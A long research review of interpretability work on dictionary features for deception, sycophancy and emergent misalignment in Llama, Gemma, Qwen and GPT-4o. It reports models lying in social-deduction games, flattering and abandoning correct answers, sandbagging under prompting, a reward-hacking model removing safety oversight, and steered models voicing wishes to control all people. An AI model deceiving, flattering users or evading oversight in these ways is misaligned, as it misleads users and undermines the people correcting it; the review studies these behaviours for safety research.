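An answer that places an order has to state a quantity and probably contains something that looks like trading code, while a refusal is more likely to mention the rules. The features could separate the two groups by responding to these differences rather than to dishonesty. The groups also don't obviously differ in dishonesty, because making an illegal trade isn't a lie. In the original scenario, the lie comes later, when the trader reports to its manager. A more useful test would compare traders who make the same trade and then either admit or deny using the tip.

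### Why the features failed

Misleading labels explain much of this. Two features with very similar labels scored 0.851 and 0.182 on the same games, and a grammar feature produced confessions. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* adds evidence from a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Anthropic had trained to hide an objective. It compared 3,573 pairs of replies that either concealed or admitted the objective, and found that 43 of 65,536 features differed between the two. One of the features the author inspected responds to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to openings such as "That's an excellent question". A search for "deception" would have missed them. However, they may only track the wording of the replies, and the analysis did not test them by steering. The difference also disappeared when the author averaged activations over the whole conversation,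 so whether a feature looks informative can depend on which tokens are used.

Weak steering tools are a less convincing explanation, because steering features from the same dictionary can change a model's yes-or-no answer. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered Llama with features for deception and role-play, including "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "Acts of deception and dishonesty". They adjusted two to four features together, at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 in either direction. After a prompt that told Llama to focus on its own focus, it said it was conscious in 96% of trials with the features turned down and 16% with them turned up. Nobody knows which answer is true, so this result can't show that the features control honesty.

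Berg and colleagues also ran TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama scored 0.44 for truthfulness with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. Both figures come from steered models, so turning the features up may simply have damaged the answers. However, Berg and colleagues kept the steering within ±0.6, the range in which Goodfire's features were reportedly most stable, while the Secret Agenda team went to ±1, where some of its outputs became incoherent.

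Steering experiments also need a control, as *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging* shows with the same dictionary. Prompting Llama to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering some features related to evaluation or deception partly restored accuracy, but so did steering a feature for Japanese emoticons. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes corrects itself while steering is still pushing it off topic. It did so explicitly in only 3.8% of cases, too few to explain why the lies persisted.

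The dictionary might also lack a feature for this kind of lie, or the model might spread the relevant computation over many features. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* shows that steering can work on lies in the related Llama 3.1 70B, where subtracting a direction built from labelled examples turned most fabricated answers into honest ones. In a small sample of 29 scenarios, a direction from instructed lies worked in 28 (96.55%) and one from uninstructed lies in 25 (86.2%), compared with an average of 35% for random directions. The steering covered layers 19 to 32, whereas Goodfire's dictionary reads layer 50, where the lie may already be determined.

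Simple arithmetic shows why one feature could fail where such a direction works. Suppose the direction that controls lying is an equal mixture of $k$ perpendicular feature directions:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{d}_i$$

Pushing the activations a distance $s$ along one feature moves them only $s/\sqrt{k}$ along $\mathbf{v}$. With $k = 100$, pushing along one feature has a tenth of the intended effect, and pushing along three has three tenths. The rest of the push goes in directions unrelated to lying and may damage the text. This would fit the one case in which turning down three features occasionally stopped the lie but made the text less coherent. That fit doesn't show that Llama works this way, and a missing feature would produce much the same results.

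Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, report a success that seems to contradict both explanations. They used transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to reproduce what part of a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. They gave Qwen3-4B a secret word in a prompt and instructed it to keep the word hidden, and a user then asked for it. Turning down ten features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously withheld it. Turning down only two of the ten, one for secrets and one for obscuring information, had the same effect, while other pairs from the ten made the model reveal the word in 45.8% of cases on average.

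Lim and colleagues count any failure to reveal the word as deception, but a model that openly refuses to share a password isn't deceiving anyone. They also selected the features because steering them changed the answer. Turning the ten features *up* made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had been withholding it, so some of the effect probably came from disrupting the model. The experiment does suggest that a subject feature can control behaviour closely tied to its subject, such as keeping a secret when the subject is secrecy.

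Finally, the models may have been role-playing, and the doubt that Smith and colleagues raise about role-play applies here. Lying is a normal move in both games, and in *The Secret Agenda* there is no other player to mislead, because the researchers wrote everyone else's lines. A feature that represents real attempts to deceive might therefore correctly stay inactive. Researchers could learn more by changing the rules so that the Fascist Leader wins by admitting its role, while keeping the secret, the characters and the accusations the same. A feature that still fired just as strongly would not be tracking the lie.

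## Sycophancy and flattery features in Gemma and Llama

Sycophancy is easier to test for than lying because researchers can change what the user says and see whether the answer changes, without determining what the model believes. But the term covers several behaviours, and a feature involved in one may have little to do with the others.

### What the word covers

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
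| Praise | A user shares a limerick, and the model calls it a masterpiece. |
| Agreement with a stated opinion | A user says that remote work ruins companies, and the model agrees. It tells the next user, who loves remote work, the opposite. |
| Abandoning a correct answer | The model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The user asks, "Are you sure?", and the model switches to Sydney. |
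| Emotional validation | A user who shouted at a waiter reads that the anger was completely understandable. |
| Adopting the user's framing | A user who was nearly hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. The model offers tips and never mentions that some fear is useful. |

The car example comes from *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for social forms of sycophancy. The benchmark also covers moral endorsement (telling users they are right instead of pointing out what they did wrong) and indirect language that avoids firm advice.

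Some behaviours counted as sycophancy are often harmless. *FIGS* (2026) criticises ELEPHANT's validation score for counting any acknowledgement of a user's feelings, even when the rest of the reply is correct and independent. A feature that raises this score may therefore make the model warmer without making it more sycophantic.

### Whether one feature could stand for all of them

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. In their example, a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model's reply, "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5," counts as both sycophantic agreement and praise. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view.

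The study used one dense direction per behaviour instead of dictionary features, building each from the difference in average activation between labelled examples. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Adding one direction to the activations changed the corresponding behaviour and had little effect on the other two. Steering had a similar pattern of effects in Llama 3.1 8B.

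The two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the user's claim is true, so the directions might separate truth from falsehood and have little to do with the user. The steering results are some evidence against this, because a general push towards falsehood should have made the model reject correct claims too, and the model rarely did so.

If praise and agreement are separate, a feature labelled "flattery" won't necessarily control both. Claude's sycophantic praise feature seemed to control both, but the only evidence was a single transcript.

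Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, looked for sycophancy features in Goodfire's 65,536-feature dictionary for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave Llama questions from users who had described their politics and background. Llama wrote a neutral answer, then rewrote it three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. The researchers kept features whose average activation never fell with each step away from neutral, in one direction or the other.

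The combined activation of these features had a rank correlation of 0.75 with overt flattery, as scored by another model. Its correlation was only 0.03 with both conforming to the user's beliefs and failing to correct false assumptions, no better than for random features. The rewrites probably explain this. When asked to be more sycophantic, Llama added compliments but ended up agreeing with the user less. On a scale from 0 to 4, flattery rose from 1.20 in the neutral answers to 4.00 after one rewrite. Belief conformity rose from 1.56 to 1.68 and then fell to 0.96. Failures to correct the user were rare at every level, so this data could hardly have revealed a feature for them.

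The features' original machine-written labels included these:

- God's omnipresence and timeless nature
- List structure markers in German and Russian descriptions of qualities
- Quality signifier tokens in image generation prompts
- Technical discussions of icons in programming contexts

Searching the original labels for "flattery" would have found none of these features. Bohacek and colleagues wrote new labels, changing one from God's omnipresence to "sycophantic elevation" through divine and cosmic praise. I'm wary of calling this change a correction.

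The new labels came from passages in the flattering rewrites, one of which addresses the user as "Dearest Supreme Being". A feature for gods would fire on that phrase, so the old label may still describe the feature better on ordinary text.

Clamping the selected features to zero gave an average ELEPHANT score of 0.33 over 50 questions (lower is less sycophantic). The better of two anti-sycophancy prompts also scored 0.33, and steering with a dense direction scored 0.43. The comparison does not include an average score for the unsteered model. In the published example of success, the steered model chooses option C on a question that offers only A and B.

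### Features for being addressed

Unlike a base model, which continues a text, an assistant answers somebody. *No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, October 2026) calls this quality of being directed at someone "addressivity", a term from the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin. Developers train assistants to satisfy the person they are answering, and the paper hypothesizes that this training links the recognition of an addressee to sycophancy.

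They tested it on the base and assistant versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with a separate dictionary for each version. They took 2,000 texts from collections of dialogue, trivia and practical requests, and presented each text in contrasting ways:

- *Template:* the text appears either in the chat format the model was trained on or in an unfamiliar one.
- *Context:* the instruction is either to respond to what the user says or to continue the text.
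- *Pronoun:* an opinion belongs either to the user ("I think the answer is B") or to someone else, such as a friend or colleague.

For the context and pronoun cues, a language model filtered out cases where the model being studied hadn't behaved as intended. The researchers then averaged each feature's activation over the reply and compared the two conditions. For each cue, they kept one feature that was more active when the text was addressed to the model and one that was more active when it wasn't. For pronouns, the contrast was between the user's own opinion and a third party's. Base models have no chat format of their own, so the researchers selected no template features for them.

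The team tested whether these features mattered for recognising an addressee by removing each feature's direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. The model then had to identify the intended recipient of the next message in a four-person chat. Accuracy fell in most cases, in both base and assistant versions, so the base models could already recognise an addressee. The team also repeated the context and pronoun searches with differently worded cues and found the same features.

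The team then steered by adding each feature's direction at every token. They chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, within 5% of normal. The context features had the strongest effects overall. The table gives the results for these features in the assistant versions, with the continuation feature on the left of each group and the conversation feature on the right.

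| Measure | Gemma: continuation | Gemma: unsteered | Gemma: conversation | Llama: continuation | Llama: unsteered | Llama: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Validation, moral-judgement posts | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Framing, moral-judgement posts | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Framing, subjective statements | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
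| Debate turns before changing sides | 3.76 | 3.18 | 2.39 | 3.46 | 2.77 | 2.17 |

The top row is the share of correct exam answers that the model changed to wrong ones after the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The moral-judgement posts come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Human readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. Scores on those posts are the model's rate minus the rate in human replies. Unsteered Gemma validated the posters' feelings 50 percentage points more often than people did, and steered Gemma 81 points more often. For subjective statements, the score is the model's rate minus 0.5.

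Across all features and benchmarks, 58 of 60 comparisons for Gemma's assistant version were statistically significant in the expected direction, as were 54 of 60 for Llama's. Some of Llama's comparisons are counted more than once, because the template and pronoun searches turned up the same feature for being addressed. In the base models, none of Gemma's 32 comparisons and only four of Llama's met the same standard.

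Random features at the same layers and strengths mostly had little effect. For example, they gave an average validation score of 0.47 at the strength of Gemma's conversation feature. The debate results are less convincing, because random features at the strength of Llama's template feature made the model change sides after 2.22 turns on average, earlier than the template feature did (2.63).

Gemma's conversation feature had the largest effect on abandoned answers, but it also lowered the model's initial exam accuracy from 71.5% to 66.6%, and a model that is less confident in its answers may abandon them more easily. The template and pronoun features didn't lower accuracy in this way, but they raised the share of abandoned answers only to about 0.77. The jump in validation is open to the objection in *FIGS*, since a model pushed towards speaking to someone will mention that person's feelings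 more often. Warmth doesn't so easily explain why Gemma also adopted the posters' framing more often.

The results in base models may be weak partly because the team steered some of them much less. In Gemma, the team steered the conversation feature at strength 70 in the assistant version and 7 in the base version. But the pronoun feature for the user's own opinion worked at strength 5 in the assistant version and failed at strength 7 in the base version, at the same layer. Llama's base version responded to steering, though not consistently. Its continuation feature cut the rate of abandoned answers from 0.48 to 0.29, but its two pronoun features, which should have had opposite effects, both raised it.

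Sun and colleagues also steered the base and assistant versions of each model with the same feature, taken from the base model. When a user proposed a wrong exam answer and asked, "Am I right?", steering raised Gemma's rate of saying yes by 36 percentage points in the assistant version and 2.5 in the base version. Llama's answers to this question hardly changed in either version. On the moral-judgement posts, however, steering raised the rate at which Llama cleared the poster of wrongdoing by 37 points in the assistant version and 20 in the base version. The feature therefore seems to influence sycophancy more after assistant training.

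None of these features came from a search for sycophancy, although the team tuned the steering strengths on sycophancy scores. Like OpenAI's "provocative" feature, they influence a behaviour that they don't describe. They would make poor detectors of sycophancy, because an assistant addresses someone in almost every conversation, including those where it tells the user they are wrong.

### An assistant for John

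Chat formats normally mark the human's turn with the word "user", so a model could learn to please only whoever has that tag. The team tested this by training the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B as assistants with "John" in place of "user". The models first learned to imitate example replies, then went through preference training, where they learned to favour the better of two replies.

The 9B model abandoned 55% of its correct answers when John challenged them, and an average of 54% when the challenger had one of five other names. Its validation score on the moral-judgement posts was 0.49 both for John and for the other names. The 2B model showed similarly small differences.

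That is good evidence that the name doesn't matter. Sun and colleagues also conclude that the presence of an addressee elicits sycophancy. But every name appeared in the same slot of the same chat format, so this experiment had no condition without an addressee, and the evidence for that conclusion has to come from the steering results.

The kinds of sycophancy developed differently in the same models. In the 9B model, imitation training raised the validation score from 0.04 to 0.45 but barely changed the share of answers the model abandoned under pressure, which was 59% compared with 58% in the base model. Preference training then lowered that share to 55%. The researchers' claim that imitation alone is enough to induce sycophancy therefore holds for this model's validation but not for its answers under pressure. Google's own assistant version of Gemma 2 9B also validates far more than the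 base version, but it adopts the framing of moral-judgement posts less often (0.24 compared with 0.35).

### Giving way on facts and on opinions

Even giving way under pressure may involve more than one behaviour. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In factual sycophancy, the model first corrects a false claim, then accepts it when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, the model first takes a neutral position, then adopts the user's view.

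The July 2026 study generated 3,000 conversations of each type. Another model wrote the user's opening message and the assistant's first reply. The user then objected with one of ten stock phrases, such as "That's plain wrong", and Gemma 3 12B or Llama 3.1 8B wrote the next reply. GPT-5 judged whether that reply gave in to the objection, and a human annotator agreed with 88 of a sample of 100 labels.

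The team used sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies to build a dense direction for each form of sycophancy, again without a dictionary. In Gemma, the factual and opinion directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 at the layer used for steering. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular.

The researchers then steered each form with its own direction and with the other form's direction. The table gives the range, in percentage points, over which steering changed the rate of giving way.

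| Form of sycophancy measured | Direction used | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 68 | 22 |
| Factual | Opinion | 64 | 11 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 80 | 59 |
| Opinion | Factual | 82 | 19 |

In Gemma, either direction works about equally well for both factual and opinion sycophancy. In Llama, swapping the directions removes half the effect on factual sycophancy and two thirds of the effect on opinion sycophancy. Applying Llama's two directions together, each with its own strength, reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single direction built from both kinds of example. The improvement for factual sycophancy was smaller, with 9% compared with 11%. Some improvement is unsurprising, since two adjustable strengths give researchers more settings to choose from.

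Gemma's shared direction may partly reflect a stock apology. In the published examples, Gemma gives way on a fact with "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and on an opinion with "You're right to push back." A simple classifier using only the words of the replies separated Gemma's two kinds of reply almost as well as a probe on its activations, though this worked less well for Llama. A direction for apologetic openings could also produce the steering results, because a reply that begins by saying the user is right will usually go on to agree.

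If the difference between the models is real, a label such as "agreeing with the user" could be adequate for a feature in one model but too broad in another. Baez and colleagues didn't look for such features, so their results can't show whether a dictionary for Llama contains separate features for agreeing about facts and agreeing about opinions.

### Features followed through a chain of reasoning

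Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can shift the answer towards the user's view or away from it. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, asked models questions with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is (A)". They counted an answer as sycophantic if the model dropped its original choice for the suggested one. Reasoning generally reduced sycophancy. For example, when Qwen 2.5 7B had originally been right, it switched to the user's wrong hint in 38% of cases without reasoning and 8% with it.

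The team also tracked dictionary features through the reasoning of Qwen, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They searched Neuronpedia for the word "sycophantic" and selected the features whose labels matched best. For each model, they then compared 50 samples in which reasoning had corrected a sycophantic answer with 50 in which the final answer was sycophantic. They divided each chain of reasoning into 100 parts and summed each feature's activation in each part.

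In the corrected samples, the features were typically active early on, fell sharply in the first half and stayed low. In the sycophantic samples they fell less, or rose. This fits the idea that the pull of the user's hint fades during good reasoning. The labels make that hard to accept as it stands:

| Model | Labels that fit | Labels that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | People pleasing; insincerity or flattery | Politics; betrayal; fierce |
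| Gemma 2 9B | Persuasion and influence; manipulation and power dynamics | The word "follow"; infiltration and disguise; sports fans |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Receiving compliments; favouring an idea or opinion | Presidential; tragic; "icial" |

Most of the selected features concern social life in general, so their activation would fall as a chain of reasoning moved from the user's suggestion to algebra, regardless of any tendency to agree with the user. The questions also included everyday moral dilemmas, on which the models were more sycophantic than on questions with a correct answer. If the sycophantic samples contained more of these dilemmas, features for friendship and respect would stay active because of the subject. Tracking 50 features with unrelated labels through the same samples would have tested whether subject matter explained these patterns.

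Feng and colleagues also scaled each feature's activation separately, so a feature that barely fired could look as prominent as one that fired strongly. They describe the feature analysis as illustrative rather than as independent evidence. Their main evidence that sycophancy changes during reasoning comes from another method, which translates the activations at each layer into predicted answers.

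### Labels as a filter for steering vectors

Labels may be more useful for improving a steering direction than for finding one. *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) began with a dense direction, $\mathbf{v}$, built from 50 pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to multiple-choice questions. A direction built from so few examples includes much that is unrelated to sycophancy.

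In a dictionary for Llama 3 8B, 108 features were more active on the sycophantic answers. GPT-4o-mini read their labels and judged 100 of them irrelevant, including one for programming and function calls and another for Twitter handles. The researchers combined these into a noise vector. They then searched the rest of the dictionary for labels similar to those of the eight relevant features, which added 12 more. The refined direction is

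$$\mathbf{v}' = \alpha_1 \mathbf{v} - \alpha_2 \mathbf{v}_{\text{noise}} + \alpha_3 \mathbf{v}_{\text{useful}}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_{\text{useful}}$ is the average direction of the 12 added features and the $\alpha$ values set the strength of each part.

The steering was meant to make the model more sycophantic. On 50 open-ended questions, the model gave sycophantic answers 2% of the time without steering, 20% with the original direction and 34% with the refined one. Only removing the noise gave 24%, and only adding the 12 features gave 30%. The gain from 20% to 34% is seven answers, and the team tuned the strengths separately for each behaviour. Still, the refined direction also beat the original on the four other behaviours they tested, so the labels probably carried some useful information.

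The published examples of relevant sycophancy features all have labels about agreement, consensus or affirmation, and none about praise. This fits the team's definition of sycophancy as putting agreement with the user's beliefs ahead of accuracy. In one answer, the steered model suggests telling someone who believes the sky is green that this is "a valid perspective for you", without any flattery.

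But a label about agreement doesn't specify what the model is agreeing to. GPT-4o-mini also accepted one of these features, "expressions of agreement or affirmation in conversations", as relevant to corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it and change its goals. Turning that feature down to reduce sycophancy might also make the model less willing to accept correction.

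## Features for malicious characters, manipulation and power-seeking

A model can also start to misbehave in many ways at once. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that most of the effect disappeared when Betley's team presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, which suggests that the intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

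OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example in which a user needs money quickly and asks GPT-4o for ten ideas. The model normally suggests freelance work, but after it was fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance, its list begins with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

### From 2.1 million features to ten

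Wang and colleagues created datasets of bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong version of each answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of these datasets, or on insecure code, made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers in the same fields did not. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

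Their search started with the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation rose most after fine-tuning, averaged over nine misaligned models. They used steering to narrow these to 40, and then to the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherence at or below 10%. The table lists these ten with their ranks among the original 1,000.

| Rank | Name | Texts on which it fires |
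|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | Satirical bad advice that encourages reckless or unethical schemes |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic remarks in reported speech |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic question-and-answer banter |
| 340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
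| 274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from various franchises |
| 401 | Miscellaneous fiction and narration | Text of mixed genres |
| 249 | Understatement | Stories that play down something important |
| 269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment and other experiences |
| 573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue in the first person |

Nine features had a larger rise in activation than the toxic persona feature, but none of them was among the final ten, so a large rise was a poor predictor of a large effect. The final ten include no feature named for deception, manipulation or power.

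### The toxic persona

On web text, the toxic persona feature fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as captured German airmen laughing about the buildings and crowds they attacked, and a character in a Harry Potter story who plans to trap Harry into marriage. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and most strongly on those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Its peak activation separates these prompts from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93.

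This feature controlled misalignment more than any other feature tested. When it was turned up, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character. When offered one wish, it asked for "unlimited control over the lives of all people". Wang and colleagues give the size of the effect only in charts. Turning the feature down almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but OpenAI notes that a good deal remained in the model trained on bad legal advice.

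The rise in the feature's average activation also perfectly separated the aligned models studied from the misaligned ones, and activations on a single test prompt were often enough to tell them apart. The researchers had chosen the feature because its activation rose in nine of these models, so the result is partly circular. A developer could use this test to decide whether a newly trained model needs investigation, but it has not been shown to identify which of a model's replies are harmful.

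The feature may be most useful as an early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good training data, the feature's activation rose substantially with only 5% bad examples. The misalignment score was still zero at that point, and became clearly positive only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

A further experiment suggests why training activates the feature. Turning it up in GPT-4o before any fine-tuning lowered the log-loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. A model that becomes more like the toxic persona therefore predicts bad advice better, which is what the training rewards, but it also becomes malicious on other subjects.

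### Which feature goes with which misbehaviour

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on 179 prompts covering a wider range of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate. The sarcasm and satire feature reduced its accuracy, and the feature for sarcasm in fiction had the strongest effect on how often it gave absurd answers. The sarcasm in fiction feature was also more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, which gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice. But no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's mix of misbehaviour.

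The study's clearest evidence on deception comes from a different model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that cheated on the tests used to check them. It scored 0% on the main misalignment measure, although the toxic persona feature became more active. Compared with a model trained on honest answers, it more often did three things:

- It confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have ("tool deception").
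- It removed safety oversight when this helped with another objective.
- It invented facts about events after its training data ended.

Among the 100 features most active on these prompts after fine-tuning, the team found one that fires on conversations in which one character lies to another. Turning it up in GPT-4o raised all three scores, and it had the second-largest effect on tool deception. This is a rare case of a feature labelled "deception" making a model more deceptive by some measure. But the effect was not specific to deception, and a model that answers confidently without the necessary tool could be hallucinating rather than lying. A feature for descriptions of crimes had the largest effect on sabotaging oversight.

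### The helpful assistant that fades

Some features whose activation falls during fine-tuning can restore good behaviour when turned back up. In its December 2025 follow-up, OpenAI ranked the ten that did this best. Five respond to explanations or advice, and two to answers in question-and-answer text. The other three respond to sad news, quotations in official announcements, and formal documents.

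Turning down many of these features did little to misalign the original model. The toxic persona and its relatives can both misalign the original model and realign a misaligned one. Dupré la Tour therefore describes the first group as protective and the second as active drivers of misalignment. A developer could in principle suppress the drivers or restore the protective features.

He calls the feature that fell the most the "assistant persona". Turning it back up had nearly eliminated misalignment and kept incoherence below 1%, whereas all the other restorative features made the models less coherent. The web texts that activate it most are instructional and consumer advice, in a tone that reminds him of ChatGPT. GPT-5 described answers written with the feature turned up as clear, neutral and practical, and answers with it turned down as creative, abstract and whimsical. That sounds more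 like a difference in style than in morals, so perhaps a model has trouble giving misaligned answers in the style of consumer advice.

### Villains and manipulators in open-weight models

The replication in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Its dictionaries were trained on chat data as well as web text. Early comparisons suggested that dictionaries trained only on web text yielded fewer relevant features.

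One Llama feature fires on jailbreaks that ask for an evil character. With it turned up, the model planned a nuclear disaster when offered a wish. Another fires on texts, including educational ones, about gaslighting and abusive relationships. With that one turned up, the model said that as ruler of the world it would isolate people who disobeyed and make them feel bad. A feature that responds to a subject can therefore make the model act out that subject. In Qwen, the relevant features included ones for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains such as Sauron.

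Removing ten such features from one layer of each model significantly reduced misalignment without eliminating it. The features also seem fairly stable. When the author repeated Llama's fine-tuning with three random starting points, 145 of the 200 features that changed most were the same each time, including all ten selected features.

These features had also risen in a model trained on good medical advice. To account for this, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (August 2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, so that changes any medical training would cause largely cancel out. The study covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, law and security.

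Most of the features that changed were unrelated to misbehaviour. Among the rest, groups of features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models. Features for refusal, empathy, crisis response and the assistant's identity fell.

The team picked 126 features, mostly by their labels, and steered the aligned models with each. Twenty-five produced misalignment while keeping incoherence at or below 10%, and the table shows eight of these. The last column gives the share of misaligned answers from a model trained on bad legal advice, before and after the team turned the feature down.

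| Feature | Model | Misaligned answers when turned up | Bad-legal-advice model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful jailbreak persona | Gemma 3 | 62.1% | 25.4% → 16.3% |
| Megalomaniacal declarations | Gemma 2 | 35.9% | 16.7% → 0.4% |
| Propagandistic praise | Llama | 24.6% | 23.8% → 2.1% |
| Abusive control language | Llama | 20.8% | 23.8% → 10.8% |
| Machiavellian strategist | Qwen | 16.3% | 21.3% → 17.9% |
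| Clandestine operations | Gemma 2 | 12.5% | 16.7% → 3.3% |
| Deceptive entrapment | Gemma 2 | 7.1% | 16.7% → 14.2% |
| AI colonisation | Gemma 3 | 4.4% | 25.4% → 8.8% |

The 62% from a single Gemma 3 feature far exceeds the 35% from the worst fine-tuning of any model. With the feature turned up, Gemma called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes adding that they were hypothetical. But turning the same feature down only moderately repaired the model trained on bad legal advice. Vetter and colleagues suggest that turning a feature down works best when it matches whatever is driving that model's misalignment. Some of the repaired models also exceeded the 10% limit on incoherence, as the Gemma 2 ones already had before steering.

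The deceptive entrapment feature, which fires on disguises, bait and lures, had a weak effect in both directions. But the test measured general malice, so the feature might have had a larger effect on a test of deception.

Labels were useful here, although four out of five selected features failed. The team also steered each of the three smaller models with 50 features chosen at random from those that had changed most. At the most effective strength that kept answers coherent, these random features produced misalignment in 0.06% to 0.20% of answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. Steering strongly in an arbitrary direction therefore probably would not have made the models malicious.

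### The web pages behind the features

Vetter and colleagues then looked for the kind of text the models might have learned these features from. The four models' training data is not public, so the team used one million web pages, spread evenly over 24 topics, from an open collection. For each of 23 features, they ranked the pages by the feature's average activation and examined the top 1,000.

Some features activated most strongly on text about villains, often from fan sites about fictional characters. Others activated most strongly on accounts of domination, including first-person stories of abuse and reports by vigilantes who described harm as self-defence. The sarcasm features activated on pages about almost anything, as long as the writing was mocking or cynical. Strong activation on these pages doesn't show that a model learned the feature from them, or even that they were in its training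 data.

The team then fine-tuned three of the models on selected pages, each paired with a suitable question. This didn't produce coherent misalignment. In the worst case, 4.6% of Gemma 3's answers were misaligned and 32% were incoherent. The team also had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. After training on these, Gemma 3 gave 25 misaligned answers out of 240 (10.4%), and fewer than 10% of its answers were incoherent. With randomly chosen pages, 19 of 480 answers were misaligned (4.0%).

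So the subject matter had some effect, but the text also had to look like an assistant's reply or have been phrased by a model. The experiment can't separate those two explanations. Wang and colleagues found similarly that human-written wrong answers caused little misalignment in GPT-4o unless the model also became incoherent, and barely activated the toxic persona feature. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model already knows to the role of assistant. If so, training on a villain's biography would do this poorly because nobody in it is an assistant.

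### A trait, a character or a style

A feature that makes a model malicious could represent a trait such as cruelty, a type of character with that trait, or the way such characters talk. Wang and colleagues favour the view that the toxic persona feature represents a type of character. The feature responds to many kinds of disreputable speaker and to prompts that assign the model a new character. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini provides some independent support. After training that rewarded bad answers, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it should answer as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

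It is harder to rule out that these features represent only style. Steered models sound like exaggerated villains, and several of the ten GPT-4o features respond to sarcasm on any subject. The log-loss result is evidence that the toxic persona feature represents more than style. The bad-advice datasets include polite, technical answers, such as one recommending daily aspirin before a sauna to someone with nosebleeds, and a feature that only made the prose menacing shouldn't make such answers more likely.

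Nadaf tested the question without a dictionary, in Qwen 2.5 14B. The model read identical replies after a prompt that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious. Since the words were the same, any difference in activations had to come from who was supposedly speaking. Nadaf used these differences from four unrelated fields to build a set of eight "persona" directions, and built similar sets for style and topic. The overlap between two sets of $k$ directions is

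$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_j$$

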